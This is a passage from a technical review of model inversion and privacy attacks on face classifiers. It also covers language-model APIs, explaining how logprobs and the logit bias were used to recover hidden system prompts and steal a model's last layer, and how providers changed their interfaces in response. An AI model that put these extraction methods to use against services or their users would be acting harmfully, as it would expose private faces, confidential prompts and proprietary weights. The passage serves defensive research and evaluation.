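LOKT's training solves a problem with the obvious way to copy a model, which is to have the service label public photographs. For some private classes, few of these photographs are similar, so the copy learns little about those classes. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked a copy made this way, accuracy was 5.9%. The same final attack on a copy from LOKT's training reached 42.1%. In the full method, the trained generator also makes another 500,000 faces, the service labels them, and the attacker uses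 them to train three larger copies.

A copy trained only on labels gives useful scores, and Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the order in which networks learn. A network learns the general patterns of a class before its exceptions, so the copy first becomes confident about faces that are typical of Ada. The original model is usually confident about those faces too. In their tests, most faces that scored above 0.9 on the copy also scored high on the original.

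### How labels compare with scores and weights

Nguyen and colleagues ran both label-only attacks on several models and compared them with the white-box attacks KED-MI (2021) and PLG-MI (2023), which train a generator using the target's weights. In all but one row, the attacker's public faces came from the same dataset as the private ones but showed different people.

| Target | BREP, labels | LOKT, labels | KED-MI, weights | PLG-MI, weights |
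|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, FaceNet64 | 73.9% | 93.9% | 81.1% | 99.0% |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 57.4% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 97.0% |
| CelebA, FaceNet64, with Flickr faces as public data | 43.0% | 62.1% | 54.2% | 95.0% |
| FaceScrub, 200 people | 40.2% | 58.6% | 55.2% | 92.5% |
| PubFig83, 50 people | 55.6% | 80.0% | 66.0% | 99.6% |

LOKT beat KED-MI on every target, even though KED-MI had access to the weights. The comparison with PLG-MI is more informative because LOKT uses PLG-MI to attack its copies of the target model, so the gap between them mostly reflects what the attacker loses by having only labels. That gap was five percentage points on the easiest target and about 33 when the public faces came from Flickr. Real attackers are more likely to be in the Flickr situation, since they seldom have public photographs that closely match the private ones.

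It is harder to say how much the scores themselves are worth. Kahla and colleagues report that BREP reached 75.7% on FaceNet64, while a decoder that normally uses scores managed only 1.7%. However, they gave that decoder a one for the target person and zeros for everyone else, so it had no real scores to work with. LOKT also did much better than the score-based MIRROR in Zhuang and colleagues' tests on undefended models. This doesn't mean that scores are useless, because LOKT used far more queries:

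| Attack | What it uses | Queries for one person | Queries for 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE | Scores | 3,500 | 302,500 |
| RLBMI | Scores | 80,000 | 24 million |
| MIRROR | Scores | 120,000 | 6.1 million |
| BREP | Labels | about 60,000 | 18 million |
| LOKT | Labels | 12.7 million | 12.7 million |

The figures for the score-based attacks follow from Li and colleagues' counts, and those for the label-only attacks come from Nguyen and colleagues' test on FaceNet64. Because the targets differed, only large differences between the figures are meaningful.

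Nguyen and colleagues say that LOKT needs 30% fewer queries than BREP, which is true when the attacker targets 300 people. But LOKT has to copy the whole model before it can attack anyone, and this takes as many queries for one person as for a thousand. At $0.001 per query, a portrait of one person would cost about $60 with BREP and $12,700 with LOKT. LOKT is cheaper only when the attacker targets more than about 210 people.

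Li and colleagues came closest to testing the same attack with and without scores. They attacked two networks that recognise 8,631 people, using SMILE's method of training a local copy. With full scores and 3,500 queries for the first person, accuracy ranged from 39% to 90%, depending on the network, the generator and the design of the copy. With 2,500 labels and no scores, it ranged from 16% to 39%. The label-only version left out SMILE's final search, which explains some of the difference. But its targets were easier, because Li and colleagues chose the people whose labels came up most often.

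Label-only attacks couldn't reach everyone, because BREP can't begin until the network gives a generated face the target's label. In one of the networks, the labels of 84% to 88% of the people had not appeared after 2,500 random faces. Li and colleagues conclude that attacking every person with labels alone isn't feasible at this scale unless the attacker is willing to send millions of queries.

Some people are much more exposed than others. Li and colleagues listed the 300 people who came up most often with a generator trained on CelebA, and did the same with one trained on Flickr photographs. The two lists shared 63 names, compared with about 10 expected by chance. These people are easy to find with either generator and have no way of knowing that they are.

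Researchers still rely on the same label-only attacks. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) lists BREP and LOKT for this setting, and *Robust Privacy* (2026) tested smoothing against BREP. A better label-only attack could still reduce the number of queries needed, as SMILE did for attacks that use scores.

### Query limits and detection

The most obvious defence against these attacks is to limit the number of queries. Under Clarifai's former limit of 5,000 a day, a full BREP run would take 12 days for each person, and a run that stopped at a radius of 7.4 would take two or three days. LOKT would take almost seven years. An attacker can open more accounts, but would need about 80 of them to finish LOKT within a month.

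The operator could also look for suspicious queries. Li and colleagues argue that a provider could easily notice an attack, because the search for one person produces many similar faces. This is reasonable, though they don't test it. It fits BREP well, since BREP sends 32 variations of the same face in every round. But LOKT sends faces meant to look like everyone the model can recognise, and they may not resemble one another any more than ordinary traffic does. To detect LOKT, an operator would probably have to rely on the number of queries, or on signs that a computer generated the faces.

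Query limits and detection work better when the service returns only labels. A limit of 5,000 queries a day hardly hinders SMILE if the service returns scores, but with only labels, the same limit makes the attacker wait longer and gives the operator more time to notice the attack.

### Giving some false labels

Ye and colleagues point out that altering the scores would do little against their attack. They suggest that the service instead return a random label with a small probability $p$. They recommend keeping $p$ below the model's error rate, so that the defence adds fewer errors than the model already makes.

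Randomising even a small share of answers can still raise the error rate considerably. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and the service randomises 5% of its answers, clients get a wrong label nearly 10% of the time. Nearly twice as many errors would be hard to accept at an airport gate or in a clinic.

Ye and colleagues tried probabilities of 1%, 3% and 5% and judged the pictures by eye. At 5%, four of the ten handwritten digits became hard to recognise. On FaceScrub, the clearest change they report is a missing beard in one man's picture. They conclude that the defence works in some situations but not in others.

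An attacker who knows the probability can also correct for it. In the earlier example, the service mislabelled 10% of Ada's noisy pictures. Randomising 5% of the answers would raise the error rate to about 14.5% and lower her estimated score from 0.841 to about 0.80. The attacker can undo the change by subtracting 0.05 from the new error rate and dividing by 0.95, which gives 10% again. *Robust Privacy* found that random false labels also gave little protection against BREP.

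Random flipping mostly changes labels that don't help the attacker. For example, a false label for a clear photograph of Ada harms a client, but the label of such a photograph reveals almost nothing about where the boundary is. Stealthy Shield, which changes labels mainly near the boundary, weakened BREP and LOKT far more than random flipping weakened BREP.

### Which attackers label-only release stops

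Releasing only labels gives useful protection when the service recognises thousands of people and the attacker can make only a few thousand queries. The attacker may never find a face that the service labels as the target, especially if the target looks unlike the people in the public photographs. If the service returned confidence scores, the same number of queries could be enough to produce a recognisable portrait.

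Releasing only labels gives much less protection against someone who can send tens of thousands of queries. People in small services are more exposed, because random faces soon get every label when there are only 50 people to recognise. LOKT reached 80% on PubFig83, and 94% when it used the more varied Flickr faces. Nguyen and colleagues trained its generator for 3,000 rounds on PubFig83, compared with 20,000 for CelebA. If each round took the same number of queries, the whole attack would take about 1.8 million and cost around $1,800. That is too much for a casual attacker, but not for a criminal who wants the faces of everyone with access to a secure building.

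Releasing only labels gives no protection against an attacker who has stolen the model's weights. It protects against other attackers at least as well as any mask that keeps the label, so an operator should choose such a mask only if clients need the scores.

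## Can withheld scores be recovered? The case of language-model interfaces

An attacker who sees only labels needs many queries to estimate a single hidden score, but some language-model services have offered their clients a much quicker way to do so.

A language model is also a classifier. Given a text, it assigns a probability of coming next to each token in its vocabulary, which contains tens of thousands of words and word fragments. Many services return only the few highest of these probabilities, usually as logarithms called logprobs, which is the same top-k release used for some image classifiers.

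In this section, "inversion" means trying to recover a hidden prompt, such as the instructions that a company places before every customer's message, from the model's probabilities for the text that follows it. The attack doesn't reconstruct training data, so its success rates don't measure how exposed Ada's face is. It is relevant because it shows how clients obtained scores that a service had withheld.

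### What the probabilities reveal about a prompt

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) first tested whether next-token probabilities still depend on words much earlier in the text. The researchers replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. Later in the passages, the probabilities of likely tokens were almost the same, but those of many unlikely tokens had changed slightly.

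Morris and colleagues then trained an inverter to reconstruct the prompt from these traces. The target was Llama 2 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The inverter splits the 32,000 log probabilities into 42 pieces, and small networks convert each piece into the kind of input a language model normally receives for one token. T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters, takes these 42 inputs and generates a reconstruction of the prompt. They trained the inverter on a collection of 2.33 million prompts, with 1% held out for testing.

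The inverter recovered 27% of the test prompts exactly from the base model and 23% from the chat version. Many of the other guesses kept the form of the prompt but lost the details. For example, a question about whether Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* became one about Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. The inverter recovered only 8% of code prompts, which differed from the training data, exactly from the chat version. A similar inverter that used the model's text instead of its probabilities recovered no prompts exactly.

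Restricting the probabilities worked well as a defence. When Morris and colleagues kept only the top *k* and replaced the rest with an average value, reconstruction was poor until *k* included nearly the whole vocabulary. Raising or lowering the softmax temperature also made reconstruction worse.

Both results probably overstate the protection, because Morris and colleagues do not report retraining the inverter on the altered probabilities. In the 2019 experiment with faces, the decoder worked because it was retrained on truncated vectors. An attacker who sees every probability and knows the temperature can also undo the temperature change exactly, by multiplying the log probabilities by the temperature and renormalising.

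### Using the whole reply

Morris and colleagues used the probabilities for only one token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used those for up to 64 tokens of the model's reply, because some parts of a prompt affect only later parts of the reply. In one example, the inverter could not recover the word "afraid" until the model had written "fear". The paper's method, PILS, compresses each probability vector to roughly 4,000 numbers without losing information, which makes it practical to use so many vectors.

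| Prompts given to Llama 2 Chat | Exact recovery, best earlier method | Exact recovery, PILS |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 23% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 60% |
| Conversations about helpfulness and harm | 7% | 13% |

PILS recovered 33% of ordinary prompts from the newer Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 45% from Llama 2 Chat, using an inverter trained on 16 tokens of each reply and tested on 32. System messages, the hidden instructions that a company is most likely to want to protect, were harder to recover. On two collections of them, the token overlap between the true and recovered messages was 38% and 34%, compared with 89% for ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning the inverter on 50 examples from each collection raised the overlap to 51% and 44%. PILS is therefore a serious threat to short, ordinary prompts, but so far it recovers only fragments of system messages.

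Hiding every probability wouldn't fully protect the prompts either. In Nazir and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method that reads only the model's text recovered 21% of the ordinary prompts exactly. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch to work backwards from a reply, predicting each previous token in turn. They report better reconstructions than earlier methods.

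### How a bias exposes a hidden probability

PILS needs the probabilities of a fixed set of about 4,000 tokens at every step, but a service that returns only the top five doesn't supply them. Clients could get them with the *logit bias*, a setting that adds a number of their choice to a token's logit before the softmax. Its ordinary uses include banning a word or restricting the answer to "yes" or "no".

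Suppose a token's probability is $p$, too low to appear in the top five. Adding a bias $b$ to its logit multiplies its exponential by $e^b$ and leaves the others unchanged. Its reported probability becomes

$$q=\frac{e^b p}{e^b p+1-p}$$

If $b$ is large enough, the token enters the top five and the client can read $q$. Solving for $p$ gives the original probability:

$$p=\frac{q}{e^b(1-q)+q}$$

For example, let $p$ be 0.0001 and $e^b$ be 20,000, which is a bias of about 9.9. The biased exponential is then 2 and the other tokens total 0.9999, so $q$ is 2 ÷ 2.9999, or about 0.667. The second formula gives 0.667 ÷ (20,000 × 0.333 + 0.667), which is 0.0001, the original $p$.

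Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, prove a version of this formula for several tokens at once. They also found that it fails in practice with very large biases, because $q$ is then so close to one that rounding wipes out $1-q$. They instead compare the token with one that has no bias. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4, which falls to 0.133 when the client applies the bias. The biased token is now five times as likely as the top token. Dividing five by 20,000 shows that it was originally 0.00025 times as likely, so its original probability was 0.00025 × 0.4 = 0.0001.

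The client doesn't need to see any probabilities. In this example, the hidden token overtakes the top one when the bias exceeds the logarithm of 0.4 ÷ 0.0001, or 8.29. Morris and colleagues find this point by binary search, trying a bias, checking which token the model outputs, and halving the remaining range each time. Label-only attacks on faces also look for the point where the answer changes, but they have to alter the picture to find it, whereas a logit bias changes the score directly.

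Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the cost of several such attacks:

| What the service returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | 0.25 | 23 |
| Top logprob only, with a bias of either 0 or −1 | 1 | 6 |
| Chosen token only, simple binary search | 10 | 7 |
| Chosen token only, best method | 3.7 | 18 |

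The second row shows how hard it is to hide a score when clients can change it. The hidden token never appears in the answer, but because the probabilities must add up to one, lowering its logit by 1 raises the top token's probability, from 0.4 to 0.400025 in the example. A client can calculate the hidden probability from the size of that increase.

### Why some scores determine the others

At four tokens per query, reading all the probabilities in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. The structure of the model allows a client to manage with far fewer. Just before its output, a language model summarises the text in a list of $d$ numbers called the hidden state, $h$. The last layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, $W$, to get the logits:

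$$\ell = Wh$$

Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$ and the weights for three tokens are 3, 1 and −2. The logits are $3h$, $h$ and $-2h$. If a client knows the weights and sees that the first logit is 1 higher than the second, then $2h$ is 1 and $h$ is 0.5. The third logit is therefore −1 and the third token's probability is 0.057, although the service never returned it.

In a real model, $d$ might be 4,096 and the vocabulary 100,000. The client doesn't know the model's weights, but can use the logit bias to collect full score vectors for about 4,096 different prompts. Every later vector is a weighted combination of these, so the client needs only about 4,096 of a new prompt's scores to find the combination and calculate the other 96,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of queries needed for a full vector from 25,000 to about 800. Collecting the first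 vectors would cost roughly $500 to $2,700, but one client could collect them and publish them for everyone.

PILS relies on the same structure. About 4,096 scores contain everything in the hidden state, so the inverter doesn't need the rest. The hidden state can reveal the exact prompt. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered between 67% and 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, depending on how many candidate tokens they considered. However, their attack started from the hidden states themselves and used gradients, which a client of a closed service can't compute.

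Carlini and colleagues used the low dimension to steal part of the model. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated the size at 4,096.

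The low dimension alone does not defeat top-k release, because 20 scores can't determine 4,096 unknowns. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) calculates how much uncertainty remains when a service returns only the top probabilities. If the top 20 add up to 0.97, two sets of probabilities that both fit the released scores can differ by up to 0.03, the share that the service hides. The missing 3% may not matter to someone copying the model's usual behaviour, but it probably would to someone trying to recover the prompt, since Morris and colleagues' inverter needed nearly all the small probabilities.

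### How providers responded

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias and logprobs in the same query. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

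Developers soon noticed the change at OpenAI. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one reported that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs. The client therefore never sees $q$, so the formula can't be used. Another developer, in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, found that the service now returned up to 20 logprobs instead of five, and that banning a token no longer removed it from the list. This prevents a client from banning the 20 visible tokens to read the next 20.

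These changes made the attack need more queries but did not rule it out, because a client could still search for the bias at which the chosen token changes. At Carlini and colleagues' rates, getting 4,096 scores this way takes about 15,000 queries, compared with about 1,000 when the logprobs reflect the bias. A PILS attack that used 64 tokens of the reply would need almost a million queries for one prompt.

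OpenAI still documents both features in 2026. Its reference page *Create chat completion* lists a bias of −100 to 100 for each token and up to 20 logprobs per position, but notes that support depends on the model. Developers' tests in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found uneven support. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 returned five logprobs. GPT-5.2 returned one but produced a server error when asked for two or more. Requests to other models in the GPT-5 series failed with the message that reasoning models don't support logprobs.

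The safest change would be to remove the logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, although Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak scores. Removing the logit bias would take away a useful feature, so Carlini and colleagues suggest a list of banned tokens as a compromise. For the reason above, the service would have to apply the bans only after calculating any logprobs it returns.

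A service that keeps the bias and returns only the chosen token may leak more than the earlier attacks showed. Those attacks recover the differences between logits but not their actual values, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recover the actual values from rounding errors. Computers store larger numbers less precisely, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two, such as 32. A client can choose biases that give two tokens nearly equal scores close to 32. The service's choice between them then depends on how the computer rounds those scores, which in turn depends on the original logits.

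If the client already knows the range that the logits fall in, 52 queries are enough to recover two of them exactly. A version that also searches for the range succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for running language models. The attack assumes that the model gives exactly the same scores each time, which is often not true of commercial services. It also adds little to the threat to prompts, because the missing number doesn't affect the probabilities. It is mainly useful for copying the last layer more completely. Chen and Gong propose subtracting the highest logit from all the others before adding the bias, which hides the actual values but not the differences between them.

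### What carries over to image classifiers

Withholding scores works only if no other feature of the interface reveals them. The top-five list failed to protect language models because clients could choose which tokens appeared in it by adding to those tokens' logits. Clients of an ordinary image classifier can send a different picture, but they can't directly change a label's logit, for example by adding 9.9 to Cleo's.

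The low dimension is also less of a problem for most of the face classifiers described here. A ResNet-152 calculates its logits from 2,048 features, so a model for 1,000 people has fewer scores than features, and a few scores don't determine the others. A model that recognises 8,631 people has more scores than features, but an attacker would still need about 2,048 scores to work out the rest, and a top-five answer contains only five.

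An operator could still create the same weakness by adding a convenient feature, such as letting clients limit a search to a list of names. Suppose a face-recognition service returns only the top two scores, which for Ada's photograph are 0.844 for Ada and 0.114 for Ben. If a client limits the search to Ada and Cleo, and the service applies the softmax to just those two, it returns 0.953 and 0.047. Cleo's score is therefore 0.049 times Ada's, and multiplying this ratio by Ada's original score of 0.844 gives 0.042, the score the service had withheld.

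## Can an attacker average the randomness away?

If an image classification service crops each submitted image at random or adds fresh noise, an attacker can send the same picture many times and average the answers, which largely cancels out the random differences. How much this helps the attacker depends on their access and on what the service returns.

### Expectation over transformation

The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make adversarial examples that still fool a classifier when photographed from a new angle or in different light. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after such changes, so EOT looks for an image that fools the classifier on average over many random transformations.

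At each step, the attacker draws *n* random transformations $t_1,\dots,t_n$, applies each one to the current image $x$, and computes the gradient of the loss $L$ through both the transformation and the classifier $f$. The attacker then averages the gradients, changes the image accordingly and draws new transformations for the next step. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

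$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\big[L(f(t(x)))\big]=\mathbb E_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)))$$

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in this way. The classifier gave them the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average under new random rotations, shifts, noise and changes in size and brightness. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

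Averaging *n* independent draws divides the typical random error by the square root of *n*. Suppose the noise in each gradient is ten times as large as the signal, which is the gradient the attacker wants:

| Draws averaged | Noise relative to signal | Cosine similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

The last column assumes that the noise is at right angles to the signal, which is nearly true of random noise in an image with thousands of pixel values.

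Attackers seldom need 10,000 draws per step, because errors also cancel from one step to the next. Suppose an attacker takes 100 small steps with one draw each, and the true gradient hardly changes along the way. Together, the steps move the image 100 units in the right direction and about 100 units in random directions, which is the same ratio as for one step that averages 100 draws.

Averaging can't remove a systematic error, however. If the attacker makes the same mistake in computing every gradient, the average contains that mistake too.

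### What averaging did to defences against adversarial examples

The strongest evidence for EOT comes from attacks that make a classifier mislabel a slightly altered picture, so the figures below don't measure inversion. Most measure robust accuracy, the share of pictures the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, for example through randomness. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

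One of the six resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position on a slightly larger blank canvas. Its designers tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and robust accuracy was 32.8%. They dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced robust accuracy to zero.

Another defence included several transformations, such as cropping, JPEG compression and rebuilding the picture from patches of other pictures. Athalye and colleagues reduced its robust accuracy from over 60% to zero. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so they applied these normally but computed the gradient as if the picture had not changed.

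BaRT, the defence that applies up to ten random transformations in a row, came a year later. Raff and colleagues had averaged 40 draws per step when they attacked it, but they had estimated the gradients using small networks trained to imitate the transformations. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues tested whether these imitations had made the defence look stronger than it was. They built their own version of BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with EOT in three ways:

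| How the attacker computed gradients | Robust accuracy, 26 transformations | Robust accuracy, only the 21 with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly through imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| As if the transformations changed nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exactly, wherever possible | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Attacks that used the imitation networks did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. One likely reason is that each pixel the networks produced could depend only on pixels up to about 11 places away, while cropping and resizing a 224-pixel picture can move its contents much further. This error was systematic, so more draws would not have removed it.

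Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned a defence of this kind to be as robust as possible, using only transformations with exact gradients. Against plain EOT, its robust accuracy was 70.8%. An improved attack reduced this to 6.3%, mainly by using a different loss and forms of momentum and gradient weighting that made the steps less erratic. By comparison, a network trained on adversarial examples, with no randomness, kept 37.1%.

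The improved attack took a lot of computation, needing more than 1,000 steps before its results levelled off. It was also less effective on CIFAR-10's small pictures, where robust accuracy was 29.9%, compared with 33.8% under plain EOT. Averaging therefore weakened these defences a great deal, but didn't always defeat them completely.

Gao and colleagues found that attackers could defeat many random defences without explicit averaging. They repeated earlier attacks on five of them with only one draw per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps. The attacks succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time, compared with 100% with EOT. Against the defence that resized pictures at random, the attack used 200 gradient computations, while the EOT attack had used 30,000. These defences had too little randomness to prevent errors from cancelling out across the steps of an ordinary attack.

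Averaging did help against randomised smoothing with a lot of noise ($\sigma = 0.5$). With 1,000 gradient computations per picture, an attack that averaged ten draws at each of 100 steps succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for one that used a single draw at each of 1,000 steps.

### Why averaging may improve a portrait

An adversarial example usually has to change the picture more to survive a more varied set of transformations. This doesn't hinder an inversion attacker, who can change the whole face. A good likeness should survive the transformations anyway, so averaging over them may improve the attacker's portrait as well as cancel the defence's randomness.

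PPA already averages over random crops, and Struppek and colleagues cite EOT as a precedent. In their test on a FaceScrub classifier, removing the crops from the optimisation lowered the success rate only from 94.0% to 92.5%. Averaging matters more when PPA selects its final images. In one example, three faces that looked nothing like the target all scored close to 1.0, but their average scores under random transformations were almost zero.

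Struppek and colleagues found that selecting faces by how well their scores held up under random noise worked no better than using crops. Averaging over a service's random crops may therefore help an attacker more than averaging over its noise.

Transformations also help invert other classifiers. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used them in *Plug-In Inversion* to reconstruct typical images of ImageNet classes. Earlier methods relied on penalties for unrealistic images, and these penalties had to be tuned for each network. With random transformations, the same settings worked for many networks.

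Attackers can also vary the classifier. MIRROR's white-box version uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the search can't rely too heavily on any of them. In one example from An and colleagues, every portrait of one person had the wrong gender without dropout, and most had the right one with it. In a test on 50 people, dropout and a rule for choosing the best portrait together reduced the feature distance to the target, measured by a second network, from 65.1 to 55.9, but hardly changed attack accuracy. The test didn't show how much of the improvement came from dropout.

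Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, averaged over several models instead. They first checked 1,500 reconstructions with another network that recognised the same people. About 27% had a low loss on the target model but a high loss on the other network, which suggests that these reconstructions exploited quirks of the target. They then trained three networks of different designs to imitate the target's answers to public photographs, and averaged the attack's loss over the target and the three copies. The copies are unlikely to share all of the target's quirks, so a face with a low loss on all four models is more likely to be a true likeness.

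They tested this with KED-MI and with GMI, the attack from *The Secret Revealer*. The target was a VGG-16 that recognised people from CelebA, with and without BiDO, a defence that trains the model to keep less information about its inputs:

| Target and attack | Attack accuracy, GMI | Attack accuracy, KED-MI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.1% | 74.0% |
| No defence, with copies | 51.7% | 82.0% |
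| BiDO | 5.2% | 42.8% |
| BiDO, with copies | 23.9% | 49.3% |

The copies made both attacks stronger, but BiDO still reduced attack accuracy considerably when the attacker used them. GMI's accuracy, for example, fell from 51.7% to 23.9%. Nguyen and colleagues made larger gains against BiDO by changing the loss.

Other attacks with built-in randomness have had mixed results against defences applied during training. An and colleagues used MIRROR against two defended ResNet-50s, one trained on adversarial examples and the other trained to reveal less about its inputs. An independent network recognised 76% and 73% of the resulting portraits, respectively, compared with 74% for an undefended model. PPA did badly, even with its random crops, against a model trained with Input Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack's accuracy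 on FaceScrub fell from 85.9% to 10.9%, while the model's test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

These experiments show that randomness inside an attack can be useful. But none of these defences transformed the attacker's queries at random, so the experiments can't show how well averaging would work against a service that does.

### Attackers who hold the weights

If the transformation is separate software that runs before the classifier, an attacker with the classifier's weights doesn't have to average. They can run each face through the classifier alone and compute exact gradients.

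This wouldn't help someone making an adversarial example for a live service, because the service would still transform the finished picture. But an inversion attacker only needs to look at the finished portrait and never has to send it back to the service.

If the operator added the transformation to a finished model, tests on undefended models therefore show what happens when an attacker removes it. In the *Robust Privacy* test, smoothing with $\sigma = 0.1$ cut BREP's accuracy on FaceNet64 from 73% to 4%. An attacker with the weights could skip the smoothing and use a white-box attack such as PLG-MI, which reached 99% on an undefended FaceNet64 trained on CelebA.

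If the operator has also retrained the classifier on transformed pictures, its weights have changed, so results for the original model no longer apply. The retrained model may also recognise transformed faces better than untouched ones, and the attacker might then do better to keep the transformations and average over them. Any remaining protection would come from the retraining, since the attacker could still remove the transformation software.

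### Attackers who pay for each query

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because it takes ten seconds to break instead of one. This is reasonable when the attacker has the weights and can run as many computations as they like. It is less convincing when a service charges for queries or limits their number, because averaging then costs the attacker money or takes longer.

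How many queries the attacker needs depends on how far apart the candidate faces' average scores are. Suppose a service classifies one random crop per query, and the choice of crop typically shifts the score by 0.2. The attacker wants to pick the better of two faces whose true average scores are 0.43 and 0.61. With one query per face, the attacker picks the wrong one about 26% of the time, and with ten queries per face, about 2%. But if the true averages are 0.85 and 0.86, it takes about 800 queries per face just to make the noise as small as the difference.

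Averaging therefore takes few queries early in a search, when the faces differ greatly, but many near the end. Sending every query 100 times would raise SMILE's queries for one person from 3,500 to 350,000, which would cost $350 at $0.001 each. Under Clarifai's former limit of 5,000 a day, the attack would take 70 days instead of one. MIRROR would need 12 million queries, costing $12,000. An attacker could pay less by repeating only the queries for faces with similar scores.

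Averaging is impractical for an attack that changes one pixel value at a time. In the earlier example of a 64-by-64 colour image, the noise was about 78 times as large as the signal. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would take about 6,100 pairs of queries for each of the 12,288 pixel values, or about 150 million queries for a single step of the attack.

The operator can make repeated queries useless by always applying the same transformation to the same picture. The attacker could then average over slightly different pictures, as with Alves and Kundu's noise.

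Attackers can also do the averaging on their own computers. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker who works out which transformations a service uses can imitate them locally, unless the operator keeps changing them. SMILE and LOKT already train local copies of the target. A network trained on many noisy answers tends to learn the average answer, so such a copy might remove much of the randomness without repeated queries. It would probably need more training data to be as accurate as a copy of an undefended model.

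A service that averages the scores of many transformed copies of an input does the averaging for the attacker. If it uses 100 independent copies, the random error in each answer is a tenth of what it would be with one. The attacker gets this more precise score from a single query, while the operator does the extra computation.

### When the service returns a vote

Averaging is much less useful against a service that returns only the majority label. Suppose the service adds noise to 100 copies of a face, and the model labels each copy as either Ada or Ben. If each copy has a 55% chance of being labelled Ada, Ada wins the vote about 84% of the time, so an attacker who repeats the query can estimate how close the vote is. At 60% Ada wins about 98% of the time, and at 99% practically always. Repeating a query therefore helps only when the vote is close. Otherwise the answers are practically all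 the same, and averaging them doesn't show the attacker which way to change the image.

The attacker can instead try larger changes. Suppose the latent code has only two numbers, and the boundary of Ada's class is a straight line three units from the current code. Changes of two units never cross the boundary, so every face gets the label Ada, however many the attacker tries. With changes of six units, a third of the directions cross the boundary, and the average of those directions points straight towards it. The attacker can then move the code away from the boundary.

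BREP already widens its search like this. Nine increases in a row would make its search radius more than ten times as large and take about 300 queries, a small share of the tens of thousands the attack uses. Large changes give only a rough direction when the boundary is curved, though.

*Robust Privacy* tested BREP without averaging repeated queries or otherwise adapting the attack to smoothing. Rerunning it with a larger starting radius or more faces per round would help explain the 4% attack accuracy. If accuracy rose sharply, BREP had probably been getting too little information from each round. If it stayed near 4%, it would be more likely that the noise had changed which faces the model labels as Ada, and averaging would not correct that.

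## Does a failed attack show that the private information is safe?

A low attack accuracy can mean that a model reveals little about the people it recognises, or that the particular attack got stuck before it produced a good image of them. BREP's 4% accuracy against randomised smoothing fits either explanation. So do many other results for model inversion defences, because researchers usually test with one or two attacks at their standard settings.

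### Two small changes to the attack

In October 2026, Shailen Smith, Rasmus Torp and Adam Breuer of Dartmouth College tried to separate the two explanations in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They attacked 13 kinds of face classifier: one with no defence, nine with a published defence, and three trained with common techniques that aren't meant to protect privacy. They tested each kind with two datasets, two network designs and three versions of PPA, for a total of 156 tests.

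All nine defences change the model's training or design, and the attacker always had the model's weights. Smith and colleagues didn't test top-k release, confidence masking or input-transformation ensembles, so their results don't show that those defences fail. The study is still relevant to them because it shows how much a standard test can miss.

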